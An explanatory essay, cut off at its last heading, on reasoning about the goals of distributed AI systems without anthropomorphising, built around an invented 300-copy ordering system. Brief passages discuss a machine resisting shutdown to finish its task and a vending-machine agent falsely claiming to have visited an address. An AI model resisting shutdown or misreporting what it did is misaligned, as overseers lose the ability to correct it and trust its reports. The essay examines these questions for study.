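# How to reason about the goals and values of disembodied and distributed AI minds without assuming they are human

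## Background: minds without a body or a single location

Disembodied and distributed AI minds are artificial systems that behave in some respects as though they had a mind, but have no body to look after and no single place where they run. The main present-day examples are large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Mind" is a loose term here and does not imply that such a system is conscious. People say that a chatbot wants to help or that a trading program is trying to corner a market, and these descriptions are usually good enough. They cause problems when it matters whether they are true, for instance when someone has to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

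Engineers now build AI systems that partly fit the idea of a mind without a body, but the idea is much older than computers. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that people in every culture have spoken of ghosts, spirits, angels and gods, and that Aquinas wrote about angels in philosophical detail in the thirteenth century.

### Goals, values and utility functions

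A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about or keep. Take the navigation program on a phone. The driver enters an address and then misses a turn; the program computes a new route to the same address, and would do so again after a second missed turn or a closed bridge. Arrival at the address is the goal. A value is a standing preference that ranks outcomes across many situations, where a goal may concern only one. If the driver has ticked "avoid tolls", the address changes from trip to trip, but on every trip the program ranks a free road above a toll road of similar length. (Philosophers disagree about whether something this simple has goals in any sense worth the name.)

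A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. The navigation program might use this one:

U = −(minutes on the road) − 3 × (euros paid in tolls)

A motorway that takes 40 minutes and costs €5 scores −40 − (3 × 5) = −55. A free back road that takes 50 minutes scores −50, so the program picks the back road. If the weight on tolls were 1 instead of 3, the motorway would score −45 and the program would pick it. The weight sets how many minutes of driving one euro is worth. Doubling every score would not change the program's choices.

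A system is disembodied if it has no body whose survival or condition it must maintain. A robot vacuum cleaner has such a body, since it must return to its dock when its battery runs low. A language model doesn't, because technicians power and cool the servers and the model can do its work without attending to them. Shanahan's definition emphasises instead that animals interact in continuous time with a lasting world, through one confined body from which they perceive and act. A language model is disembodied on either definition, though it still runs on physical computers in data centres. Many animal goals, such as finding food and avoiding injury, come from the need to maintain a body, so anyone who attributes a similar goal to a language model needs some other reason for it.

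A system is distributed if many machines, copies or agents run it at once, with no single location. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a shopping cart in an online store. Machines around the world run the cart, and no single one of them is the cart. People still treat the cart as real, and a customer can put things in it and find them there later.

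### How a language model runs

Strictly speaking, a model is an architecture (the layout of a network of artificial neurons) and weights (the numbers that training sets for the connections). It does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer. A company with many customers loads identical copies of the weights onto many computers.

A language model produces text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. To produce a token, the computer feeds the conversation so far into the network, which returns a probability for each possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The stretch of text the network can take in is called its context window. Shanahan notes that an operator can halt this process between any two tokens, use the hardware for something else for any length of time, and then resume without changing what the model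 produces. A brain can't be paused this way without consequences, because the person's surroundings would keep changing in the meantime.

Because the work comes in separate steps, one server can handle many conversations at a time. Shanahan describes a single running process that serves many users at once and so amounts to many instances of the model. The text in the context window is what keeps one customer's conversation apart from another's. The model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, is a virtual instance. (Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that something close to this is what a user is talking to.)

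A conversation can also move between data centres. The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a chat in which a data centre in Vancouver processes one step, one in Virginia processes the next, and one in Texas the step after that. Ten exchanges might pass through ten running copies of the model. Keeling and Street (2026) quote this passage in *What's it like to be a chat?* but dispute Birch's conclusions. They reply that the handover makes no functional difference as long as the text so far is passed along, because the copies have the same architecture and weights, and hence the same dispositions to continue a given text. Copies with the same dispositions can still produce different words, since the choice among likely tokens usually involves some chance. Keeling and Street grant that their argument fails where an operator sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger related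 model.

Shanahan observes that a virtual instance is a transcript plus a program, so anyone with access can copy the transcript, edit it, merge it with another, or have a different model continue it. If someone copies a conversation after its tenth exchange, there are then two instances that share the same first ten exchanges.

Shanahan was writing about the chatbots of early 2024, without tools or memory across conversations, whose instances could not access one another's conversations with different users. We can no longer safely assume that instances are isolated in this way. Agents are language models with software that lets them act, for example by sending email or changing files, and a shared file is enough to connect them. When one agent writes a line into the file and another opens it, the line enters the second agent's context window and affects every token it produces from then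 on, though neither agent's weights change.

The same thing can happen among agents with thousands of different owners. *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter* (Bariach, 2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened in early 2026. Over a million agents reportedly registered within days, and they posted complaints about their users and creeds for a "Church of Molt". It is unclear how much of this the agents started themselves, because a security researcher found that the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person with a script, and a journalist got in by posing as an agent. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence about what agents do when left alone, but it does show how easily text from one agent can reach many others.

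### An invented factory

In a hypothetical example, a factory uses 300 copies of one language model to order parts. The copies share a file that each can read and add to. On most Fridays they hold orders back. The staff have noticed this and say, "It wants lower prices."

The staff may be right. But there are good reasons to think that they would talk this way even if they were wrong.

### Why people anthropomorphise

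Anthropomorphism is ascribing human traits to something non-human without adequate evidence. Psychologists often use the word more broadly, for the tendency to ascribe such traits, whether or not the ascription is correct. *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, is the best-known account of that tendency. It proposes three causes to explain why the tendency varies so much: readily available knowledge of humans, the wish to explain and predict, and the wish for company.

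People know their own case early and in detail, so that knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, reports that the brain areas active when people considered objects were the same ones used to infer what other people think. Small cues can be enough to make people apply this knowledge. In robots, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a human shape, a voice or the use of gestures is sufficient.

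A language model has no face, but it produces language, the strongest cue that a mind is present. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists first-person pronouns and phrases such as "I think" and "I understand" among the features that invite people to see a human-like mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the result, after the pareidolia that makes people see faces in clouds. The impression may persist even when people know they are dealing with a computer. However, a meta-analysis that Ferrario and colleagues summarise found that such cues had only a small average effect on users' social responses, and that the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

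Experiments directly support the idea that the wish to explain and predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation, leads people to anthropomorphise. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies that either made a nonhuman agent seem less predictable or gave people more incentive to master it. Both changes led people to anthropomorphise more. The factory fits this finding, because "most Fridays" is regular enough to call for an explanation but irregular enough to make a simple one hard to find, and everybody already knows how to explain behaviour by a want. Freire and colleagues add an explanation from the study of religion, that natural selection favoured minds that see agents too readily because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. This is plausible, but much harder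 to test than the effect of unpredictability.

Of the three causes, the wish for company matters least in a purchasing department. Epley argues that people who lack a sense of connection to others are more likely to see human qualities in things. This is more relevant to companion chatbots and to cases like the one in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, which applies the three causes to AI characters that look human and display emotion.

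Grammar may encourage anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues observe that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" the verb "says" casts ChatGPT as a speaker, though they doubt that grammar is a proper cause of it. The staff's sentence similarly uses the singular "it" for 300 running copies and a notice board, and the verb "wants" for whatever happens on Fridays.

These causes all lie largely in the observer, or in surface features that a system could have with or without a goal, so the staff's impression is weak evidence that the system wants anything. But the psychology does not show that the impression is false, because a person can have bad reasons for a true belief.

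### The opposite error

A system can have a capacity without the form that capacity takes in humans. In the factory, a notice board can serve some of the functions of a shared brain, and a program can keep a price down without feeling anything about it. Someone too wary of anthropomorphism may overlook this and conclude that the copies can't be working together towards a lower price, because they share no brain and have no feelings about money. The staff make the opposite error when they see a few human traits and assume the rest, but both errors treat the human case as the standard.

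Descartes held, as Freire and colleagues recount, that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people can respond to, because that took reason. Language models now do so across a very wide range of situations, so his claim about what a machine could produce was wrong. Whether they reason is a separate dispute.

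Bariach collects more cases of this sort, including arithmetic, chess and Go, in which machines did what people had thought only a mind could do. His list is obviously biased, since he picks cases where machines succeeded, and it can't show that any particular system has any particular capacity. But it does undermine the inference that a system is nothing to worry about if it has nothing like a human mind.

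The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A machine given that task could resist being switched off without any survival instinct, simply because it has to be running to complete the task. A system without a body can therefore have a goal, staying on, that in animals comes from the body. An inspector who checked only whether the machine fears death would correctly conclude that it doesn't, but would miss the risk that it will resist shutdown.

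One way to avoid both errors is to consider mental capacities one at a time. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a reply to arguments that seek to debunk all talk of minds in language models, holds that our everyday habit of ascribing mental states to these systems gives us grounds for doing so until someone finds a reason against it. It limits this claim to states that require few metaphysical assumptions, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, and urges more caution about conscious experience. That limit is sensible, but the appeal to everyday habit is weaker, because the three causes that Epley and colleagues describe would produce much of the habit whether or not it was accurate, especially for systems that produce human-sounding text. The case for ascribing these states therefore has to rely more on evidence from behaviour.

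Freire and colleagues worry far more about anthropomorphism but reach a similar position. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence but has no human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The word "tool" is meant to keep human involvement visible. Bariach also worries that describing what a system is pursuing can hide the human decisions behind it. At the factory, for example, somebody chose the model, wrote its instructions and set up the notice board.

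### What the staff's sentence takes for granted

"It wants lower prices" is four words long and raises at least four questions.

- Does anything here want? A supplier's website that closes early on Fridays would delay orders too, and there would be no goal to find.
- What is "it"? The word could refer to the model, to one running copy, or to all 300 together with their notice board, among other candidates.
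- Which goal is it? Lower prices would explain the Fridays, but so would keeping within a weekly spending limit, or keeping the warehouse empty over the weekend.
- Do the 300 act as one? They are duplicates, and duplicates that read the same price list may all hold back the same order without exchanging a word.

The staff could be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, each copy might be organised to get a low price on its own orders, with the notice board playing no part. Then each copy would want something, in the thin sense of having a goal, but there would be no single "it" that wanted what the copies wanted.

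## Does the system have goals at all?

The factory's Friday delays might reflect a goal, or only a supplier's website that closes early. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of question in terms of beliefs and desires, where desires are the states that lead a system to pursue goals. They disagree about what a desire is, and therefore about where an investigator should look for one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement over language models to assumptions of this kind, which are often unstated and determine what people accept as evidence.

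*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) separates the question of whether a language model has mental states from whether it helps people to talk as if it does. The staff's sentence could be a helpful way to talk even if it is false.

Some people answer no to both questions because a language model only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later training that fits a model for other work, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. *Three frameworks* makes a related point using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation: what a process is for, what procedure it follows, and what physically carries the procedure out. For example, nerve cells that compare signals from warm and cold sensors explain how a person notices heat, and it can also be true that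 the person moved into the shade to cool down. A description of how language models produce text therefore can't by itself rule out goals, though these arguments don't show that the models have any.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what the thing consists of and the laws of physics, as an engineer does when calculating how far a metal strip will bend in the heat. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing does what its makers built it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. To take the intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. If the factory's supplier publishes new prices every Monday, Dennett's method runs like this:

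1. Decide to treat the ordering system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. It has the old price lists, so it ought to believe that prices change on Mondays and have lately been falling.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds. It is there to buy parts, so it plausibly wants them cheap.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if its beliefs are true. It will hold Friday's orders back when it expects a fall, and send them when it expects a rise.

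An investigator can ascribe desires to a system without looking at its weights, but must ascribe beliefs at the same time, because a buyer that wants low prices will wait if it expects prices to fall and hurry if it expects them to rise. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), defines desire and belief in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

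Interpretationists turn this method of prediction into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. As Lederman and Mahowald define it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They emphasise that the system needs no particular internal part for each belief and need not be intelligent or conscious. Dennett thought desires were more than a convenience, because successful ascriptions of them pick out real patterns in behaviour that a purely physical description would miss.

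The usual objection is that the theory counts too many things as having beliefs and desires. A thermometer behaves just as it would if it believed that the room was at 20 degrees and wanted to report it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain the reply using a distinction from the philosopher William Child. Pure interpretationists hold that anything that can be interpreted as having a belief has it, and on some versions of their view the thermometer qualifies. Supplemented interpretationists add a background condition. Dennett's condition is that ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. Anyone who knows what a thermometer is for can already predict its readings, so ascribing a desire to report the temperature adds nothing. If someone heats it to 500 degrees, the supposed desire doesn't help either, because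 only physics predicts that the mercury will boil.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung reaches similar conclusions about other machines. A pocket calculator has no goals, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. A chess program does have goals, because an opponent can sometimes understand its play better by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. A physicist with unlimited time could predict the program's moves without mentioning goals. The explanation in terms of goals must therefore be better either only among the accounts that people can actually use, or because, as Dennett claims, the physicist would miss a real pattern.

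Another objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up replies in a giant table of every possible exchange. It might talk as well as a person, and an interpretationist who considers only behaviour seems bound to say that it has beliefs and desires. Language models are not such tables. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Still, Block's example explains why many philosophers also want to know how a system produces its behaviour.

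Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that at least some agents built on language models pass Dennett's test. They describe Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with agents running on a model from OpenAI. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plans. These conversations have little to connect them apart from the party.

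Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find similar evidence in coding agents, which break an objective into steps, run tests, and try again when a plan fails. They are more hesitant about the conclusion because the user's instructions supply the agent's goals, each session begins without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may be a patchwork of tendencies from training and from several sets of instructions. The first reason seems weak. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions still has goals, and the interpretationist's test is whether behaviour serves a goal, regardless of who chose it. Lack of memory matters less in a case like the factory, where the shared file lasts from one day to the next.

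A patchwork would be a better reason for doubt. It is closely related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent, with desires that last only as long as the conversation. Alternatively, the varied behaviour might serve one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. Almost any output might please someone, so this second suggestion is of little use until it yields a prediction, such as what the model will do when the truth would displease the user.

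The interpretationist's test, then, is whether a goal predicts behaviour in new situations better than the available alternatives, and keeps doing so when the investigator rewords the request without changing its meaning. (Researchers have built numerical measures on this idea.)

### Internal states that do the work of a desire

Representationalists hold that a desire is an internal state that stands for something and helps to cause what the system does, so behaviour alone is not enough for a system to have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions on these states from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: they must have content that the world can match or fail to match, they must have causal powers, and the everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them.

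Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Smallville agents easily meet these conditions, because each agent's observations and wants are English sentences in a file, and a program feeds the important ones to the language model when the agent plans its day. The factory's notice board could hold a desire in the same way. But if deleting the line "keep costs down" from the board changes no orders, the line has no causal power and is not a desire. The philosopher Patrick Butlin is more doubtful. In an abstract listed on PhilPeople, he observes that such systems are not obviously agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying a language model.

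That suggests looking inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe can find information that a model never uses, though, so Millière and Buckner want causal evidence as well. They cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

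Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such evidence that language models represent the world, but they consider the evidence about desires inconclusive. A model could represent an Othello board perfectly and have no preference about who wins.

Dung, drawing on Butlin, describes what more might be needed. In goal-directed control, a system represents how good each outcome would be and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes. It combines the two to get an expected value for each action, and picks the action with the highest:

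EV(action) = Σ P(outcome given action) × V(outcome)

Suppose a box of bolts costs €200 on Friday, and one of the factory's copies expects a 70% chance that it will cost €180 on Monday and a 30% chance that it will cost €210. If V is minus the price, ordering now has a value of −200. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × (−180) + 0.3 × (−210) = −189, so the copy waits.

In habitual control, the system stores a value for the action itself. It holds orders back on Fridays because doing so has gone well in the past, without representing the price that might result. On an ordinary Friday, nobody could tell it apart from a copy that weighs outcomes. But if the factory signs a fixed-price contract, the copy that weighs outcomes can work out that waiting no longer saves money, while the habitual copy will keep waiting until further training or new text in its context window changes the habit.

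A system's training gives some indication of which kind of control to expect. Butlin argued in 2022 that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning are not. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn, and supervised learning uses examples of correct outputs. In the abstract of a forthcoming chapter, *Desire in AI*, he adds that forms of learning similar to reinforcement learning are associated with desires in humans and animals. Many chatbots have had some reinforcement learning after their training on text. This is a reason to look for desires in them, but it can't show that they have any.

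Some theorists require a much closer match with people. *Three frameworks* describes Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of belief, on which evidence against a belief puts the believer in an unpleasant state, and beliefs grow stronger over time if nothing disturbs them. Language models would probably fail this test, but critics call such theories chauvinistic because they take their conditions from human psychology. *Three frameworks* compares the case to eyesight. Light-sensitive cells respond to light with one electrical change in vertebrates and the opposite change in insects. Someone studying only vertebrate sight could treat the vertebrate response as essential, but someone studying sight across all animals would need a broader definition. An investigator of AI minds similarly needs a definition of belief that isn't limited to the human case.

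Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists may find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether a language model has goals, because people can inspect everything inside the model. Researchers who have the weights can do this, but a factory that rents its model from another company sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

### Role-play and fiction

In 2025 Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending-machine business in its offices. *Three frameworks* recounts that the copy, which staff nicknamed "Claudius", managed its accounts very badly, claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

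The model need not have wanted to wear a tie. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles, while avoiding strong claims about whether there was a mind behind the role. A reader can use Sherlock Holmes's beliefs and goals to predict what he will do without thinking that he exists, and a user can predict a chatbot in the same way. *Three frameworks* uses the name "mere roleplayers" for the bolder position that language models have no mental states and that talk of their goals is useful in the way that talk of Holmes's goals is.

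Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a similar position about meaning. On this account, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but people play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who says something. Such games can teach people about the real world. For example, someone who says that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot gives the town's location correctly, though Italy isn't a boot.

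Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that the secretary could have imagined a listener while knowing that there was none. Mallory's subject is what chatbots say, but the account extends naturally to claims about what they want. "It wants lower prices" would then be like the remark about Crotone, literally false but informative about the orders.

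If these views are right, what a chatbot says about its desires is poor evidence that it has any. People often write about what they want, so a model trained on their writing will produce such sentences whether or not it wants anything. A better test is to change the model's role without changing its weights, because a goal that belongs to the character should disappear when the role changes.

*Three frameworks* raises an objection that Shanahan and colleagues also recognised. An actor who plays an angry man intends to portray anger without being angry, and that intention explains the performance. If a language model has no intentions, something else must explain why the pretence predicts its behaviour so well. One answer compares the model to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a text or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can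 make sense even though no single player planned it. This comparison suits early models, whose tone and personality wandered, better than today's assistants, which keep a steady character, take in new information, and cooperate with other agents.

The objection shows that something stable must guide the performance, but not that this something is a desire to perform. An interpretationist would say that a system that steadily behaves as if it had a goal has that goal. A representationalist would want to know what makes the behavior steady. Even if there is a goal, the objection leaves open whether it belongs to the model or to the character.

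Lederman and Mahowald discuss a more sceptical idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, and only passes on what people have written. Any purposes in its text would then come from those people. Lederman and Mahowald defend this idea against the objection that it can't explain how models produce new sentences. But they see a serious problem when a model invents a name for something new, because no earlier author used that name for that thing. This would be easy to explain if the model had intentions. The comparison fits agents even less well, because an agent can take actions that a library can't, such as sending orders to suppliers.

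### Bodies, metabolism and stakes

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, hold that all organisms have goals. Dung accepts this in a minimal sense, citing bacteria, which reliably avoid harmful substances. Some go further and argue that only living things, or things relevantly like them, can have goals of their own. A bacterium that stops feeding falls apart, so food is good for it regardless of what anyone else wants. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is no better off at 20 than at 12; only the householder cares about the difference. By the same reasoning, low prices matter to the factory's owners but not to the copies that place the orders. To apply this view to a system, we can check whether it loses anything when the supposed goal isn't met and whether it works to keep itself going.

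Dennett moved in this direction late in his career. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts that care about things in some simpler way. His inspiration was Terrence Deacon, who traces purpose back to physical processes that slow each other's decline. The talk's thesis is that complex desires must consist of simpler ones.

The talk argues for this by comparing a company with a volunteer club. A company's employees serve its goal of profit, which stays the same when one of them is replaced. A club's goals are a compromise among the things its members want, so they shift when members join or leave. On this view, a genuine mind's goals are like the club's. Such goals are also harder to fake. Changing some numbers in a spreadsheet might satisfy a company's profit motive, but satisfying a club falsely would mean deceiving each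 of its members. By this standard AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, had a rich model of the game but only a thin goal of winning, and language models may likewise have rich models but thin goals.

Functionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play, reply that these roles don't require living tissue. *Desire homuncularism* concedes this. Its requirement concerns how a system's parts work together, and a machine could in principle meet it. An investigator can test whether a system does by changing some of its parts and seeing whether the overall goal changes. Swapping one of the factory's copies for an identical one would reveal nothing, but changing what some of the copies are trying to do might.

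The company is an awkward example, however, because a firm that pursues profit through every change of staff looks clearly goal-directed. The argument may be relevant to caring, but it gives little reason to deny that the firm has a goal.

Other theorists hold the hedonic theory, on which desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a machine without consciousness would have no desires on this theory, but they reject it because someone could conceivably act from duty without taking pleasure in it. *Three frameworks* imagines aliens who have cities and art but nothing like hunger, pain or moods. We could hardly make sense of their behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires to them. The paper therefore calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, which depend little on how a system works inside, and nausea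 a "deep" one, which depends on particular bodily machinery.

Because of this distinction, the lack of a body is a strong reason to doubt a chatbot's claim to feel sick, but a much weaker reason to deny that the chatbot has a goal. Even hunger, which depends on a body, may not be a counterexample, since Butlin argued in 2017 that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire.

Another argument about bodies is that a system that has only dealt with text can't connect its words to things. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain does run from cats to the model. They add that some models now work with more than text. Google's PaLM-E, for example, combined a language model with a robot that could pick up a bag of potato chips on request. But this only answers the argument about contact with the world, and a robot arm may still have no more at stake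 than a chatbot.

### The ordering system

Several of these disagreements would lead people to expect different orders from the factory. The staff could test three of them.

| Disagreement | Change to make | One side expects | The other side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a goal that concerns prices, or does a website close early? | The supplier moves its new price list from Monday to Thursday | Delays move to the middle of the week | Delays stay on Fridays |
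| Do the copies weigh outcomes, or follow a habit? | The factory signs a fixed-price contract and tells the copies | Delays stop | Delays continue |
| Does the goal belong to a role? | The staff replace the role of thrifty buyer with that of a production manager who hates shortages | Delays stop | Delays continue |

The change of role is the hardest to interpret. A human employee who moved from purchasing to production would also change priorities, and nobody would conclude that the employee had only been pretending. If the delays stop, the staff will know they can control the delays by editing the instructions, which is useful, but they won't know whether the edit changed a desire the system had or only the role it was playing.

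*Desire homuncularism* suggests that a system with no stake in its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one that really cared about its goals would be more likely to fight for them. Russell's coffee-fetching machine could resist shutdown without caring about anything, which is a reason not to assume that an indifferent system would be easier to shut down.

The dispute between interpretationists and representationalists is partly about words. If two people knew exactly what the copies would do in every possible situation, they would learn nothing more about future orders by examining the model's internals, and they could only argue about whether to call its states desires. But nobody knows this, and evidence that a copy weighs outcomes, or that it follows a habit, helps predict what it will do in untested situations. Even an interpretationist therefore has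 reason to examine the internals.

There may also be no sharp line between having a goal and lacking one. *Three frameworks* proposes that belief-like states vary along several scales, including how well they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with one another. Dung similarly describes agency by five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons. If the copies plan several weeks of purchases but do nothing until someone prompts them, they might rank fairly high on planning and low on autonomy.

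Other disagreements make no difference to the orders. An interpretationist and a fictionalist could agree on the result of every test and still disagree about whether the system wants lower prices or it is merely useful to pretend that it does. Someone else could accept all the results but deny that the system has a goal, because they reserve the word for living things.

The choice of description can still matter morally. Many philosophers believe that someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on this view some AI systems may already have wellbeing. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* notes that many who hold the view count only "genuine" desires, and that if these must be connected to conscious experience, systems without consciousness could have no welfare. The purchasing department can predict what the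 copies will do without settling whether their desires are genuine, but no one could say whether a rise in the price of bolts is bad for the copies, as well as for the factory, without settling it.

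## Choosing what the goal belongs to

Suppose the supplier moves its price list to Thursday, the delays move with it, and the staff conclude that something in the ordering system is pursuing low prices. They still don't know the goal's bearer, meaning the entity that has the goal. If the bearer is the model, other factories that rent the same model can expect similar delays. If the bearer is one copy's conversation, the goal will end when that conversation closes.

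The question of what a goal belongs to hardly comes up with people, because each person has one body, which separates them from others and lasts for life. Philosophers call the general question the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) split it into two questions: which of the conversations and machines running at one moment belong to the same mind, and whether a mind lasts from the start of a conversation to its end. They point out that someone who regards these minds as a useful fiction faces the problem too.

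In 2025 Chalmers proposed five desiderata for whatever a user is talking to, which also serve as a yardstick for bearers:

- Interactivity: it really processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to.
- Persistence: it lasts through the conversation.
- Coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- Faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that theorists ascribe to it are the ones it appears to have.
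- Unity: it is a single system.

Chalmers was looking for a conversational partner, so the list favours bearers that last as long as a conversation. An investigator who wants to know where a goal came from may need a bearer that lasts longer.

### The model

The best reason to say the goal belongs to the model is that the model explains what the copies have in common. All 300 copies have the same weights, so if training produced a tendency to save money, that tendency could show up in every conversation.

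Chalmers rejects the model for three reasons. It is an abstract object, like a recipe, and need not run anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever the user is talking to learns the user's name and uses it later. And its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits. Choosing the model together with all the computers that run it would answer the first objection but not the third, since one customer's instructions make the model save money and another's make it spend. Goldstein and Lederman, who take an interpretationist approach, agree that ascribing beliefs and desires to the model as a whole doesn't predict its behaviour well enough.

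*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) rejects some people's suspicion that a single alien agent lies behind all this variety and shows each user an agreeable face. Those people call the agent a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The paper cites early evidence from Marks and colleagues that outside the dialogue format, chatbots behave much as they did before they were trained as assistants, for instance by producing structured data that makes no psychological sense. This counts against a hidden agent with plans of its own, though the weights could still produce simpler tendencies that appear in every role.

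### The physical machine

A server has a location, does the processing, and stops when someone cuts the power. Choosing the server as what the goal belongs to also matches how people find minds in animals, where they pick out a brain and then ask what it does.

Assigning the goal to the server runs into two problems. The first is distributed processing. Several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the network's arithmetic, may share a single step, and the next step may run in a data center in another state, so the server fails the test of persistence. The second is multi-tenancy, the practice of running many customers' conversations on one server. If a server works on the factory's bolts and a student's essay in the same second, no single goal predicts both, so it also fails the test of coherence.

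Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers what running many chats on the same hardware would mean for consciousness. Suppose that the computation behind one chat would be conscious if it ran alone. GPU clusters interweave it with the computations for many other chats, and Shiller describes two coherent positions, that the cluster contains many minds or that it contains at most one. He sees no clear way to decide between them. Elsewhere he discusses a definition that requires the components carrying out a computational system's algorithm to work mainly for that system. No single conversation on a shared server would meet this condition.

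Beckmann and Butlin use Shiller's distinction between two ways of looking for minds. In a systems-first search, we pick out a physical system and ask whether it is organised in the right way. In a patterns-first search, we look for the right organisation and then count whatever hardware implements it as the mind's physical basis, however scattered. They prefer the patterns-first search because no piece of hardware corresponds to a single conversation.

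This seems right for goals, since a goal is what behaviour is organised to bring about. But people who choose the hardware afterwards can find patterns too easily. For example, someone could collect every late order in a city and call them one hesitant buyer. To rule this out, the investigator has to show that the parts affect one another, for instance that changing what one part has read changes what another orders.

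### The conversation

A virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, avoids most of these problems. It takes in the user's words and produces the replies, it changes as the conversation goes on, and it doesn't depend on any particular server.

A virtual instance does not last through a change of model, so a conversation that passes from a small model to a larger one involves two of them. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the text of the conversation from the one before. A thread lasts through the whole conversation, but it is less unified because different networks produce different parts of it.

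The other extreme is the single forward pass, one run of the network, which yields one token. It is one continuous computation by one model, so nobody has to explain what joins its parts over time. But it is too short to plausibly have a goal. The factory's copies hold an order from Friday to Monday, whereas a forward pass ends before the next word appears. It might contain a representation of low prices, but it can't do anything about them beyond contributing one token.

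### Is the lasting partner an illusion?

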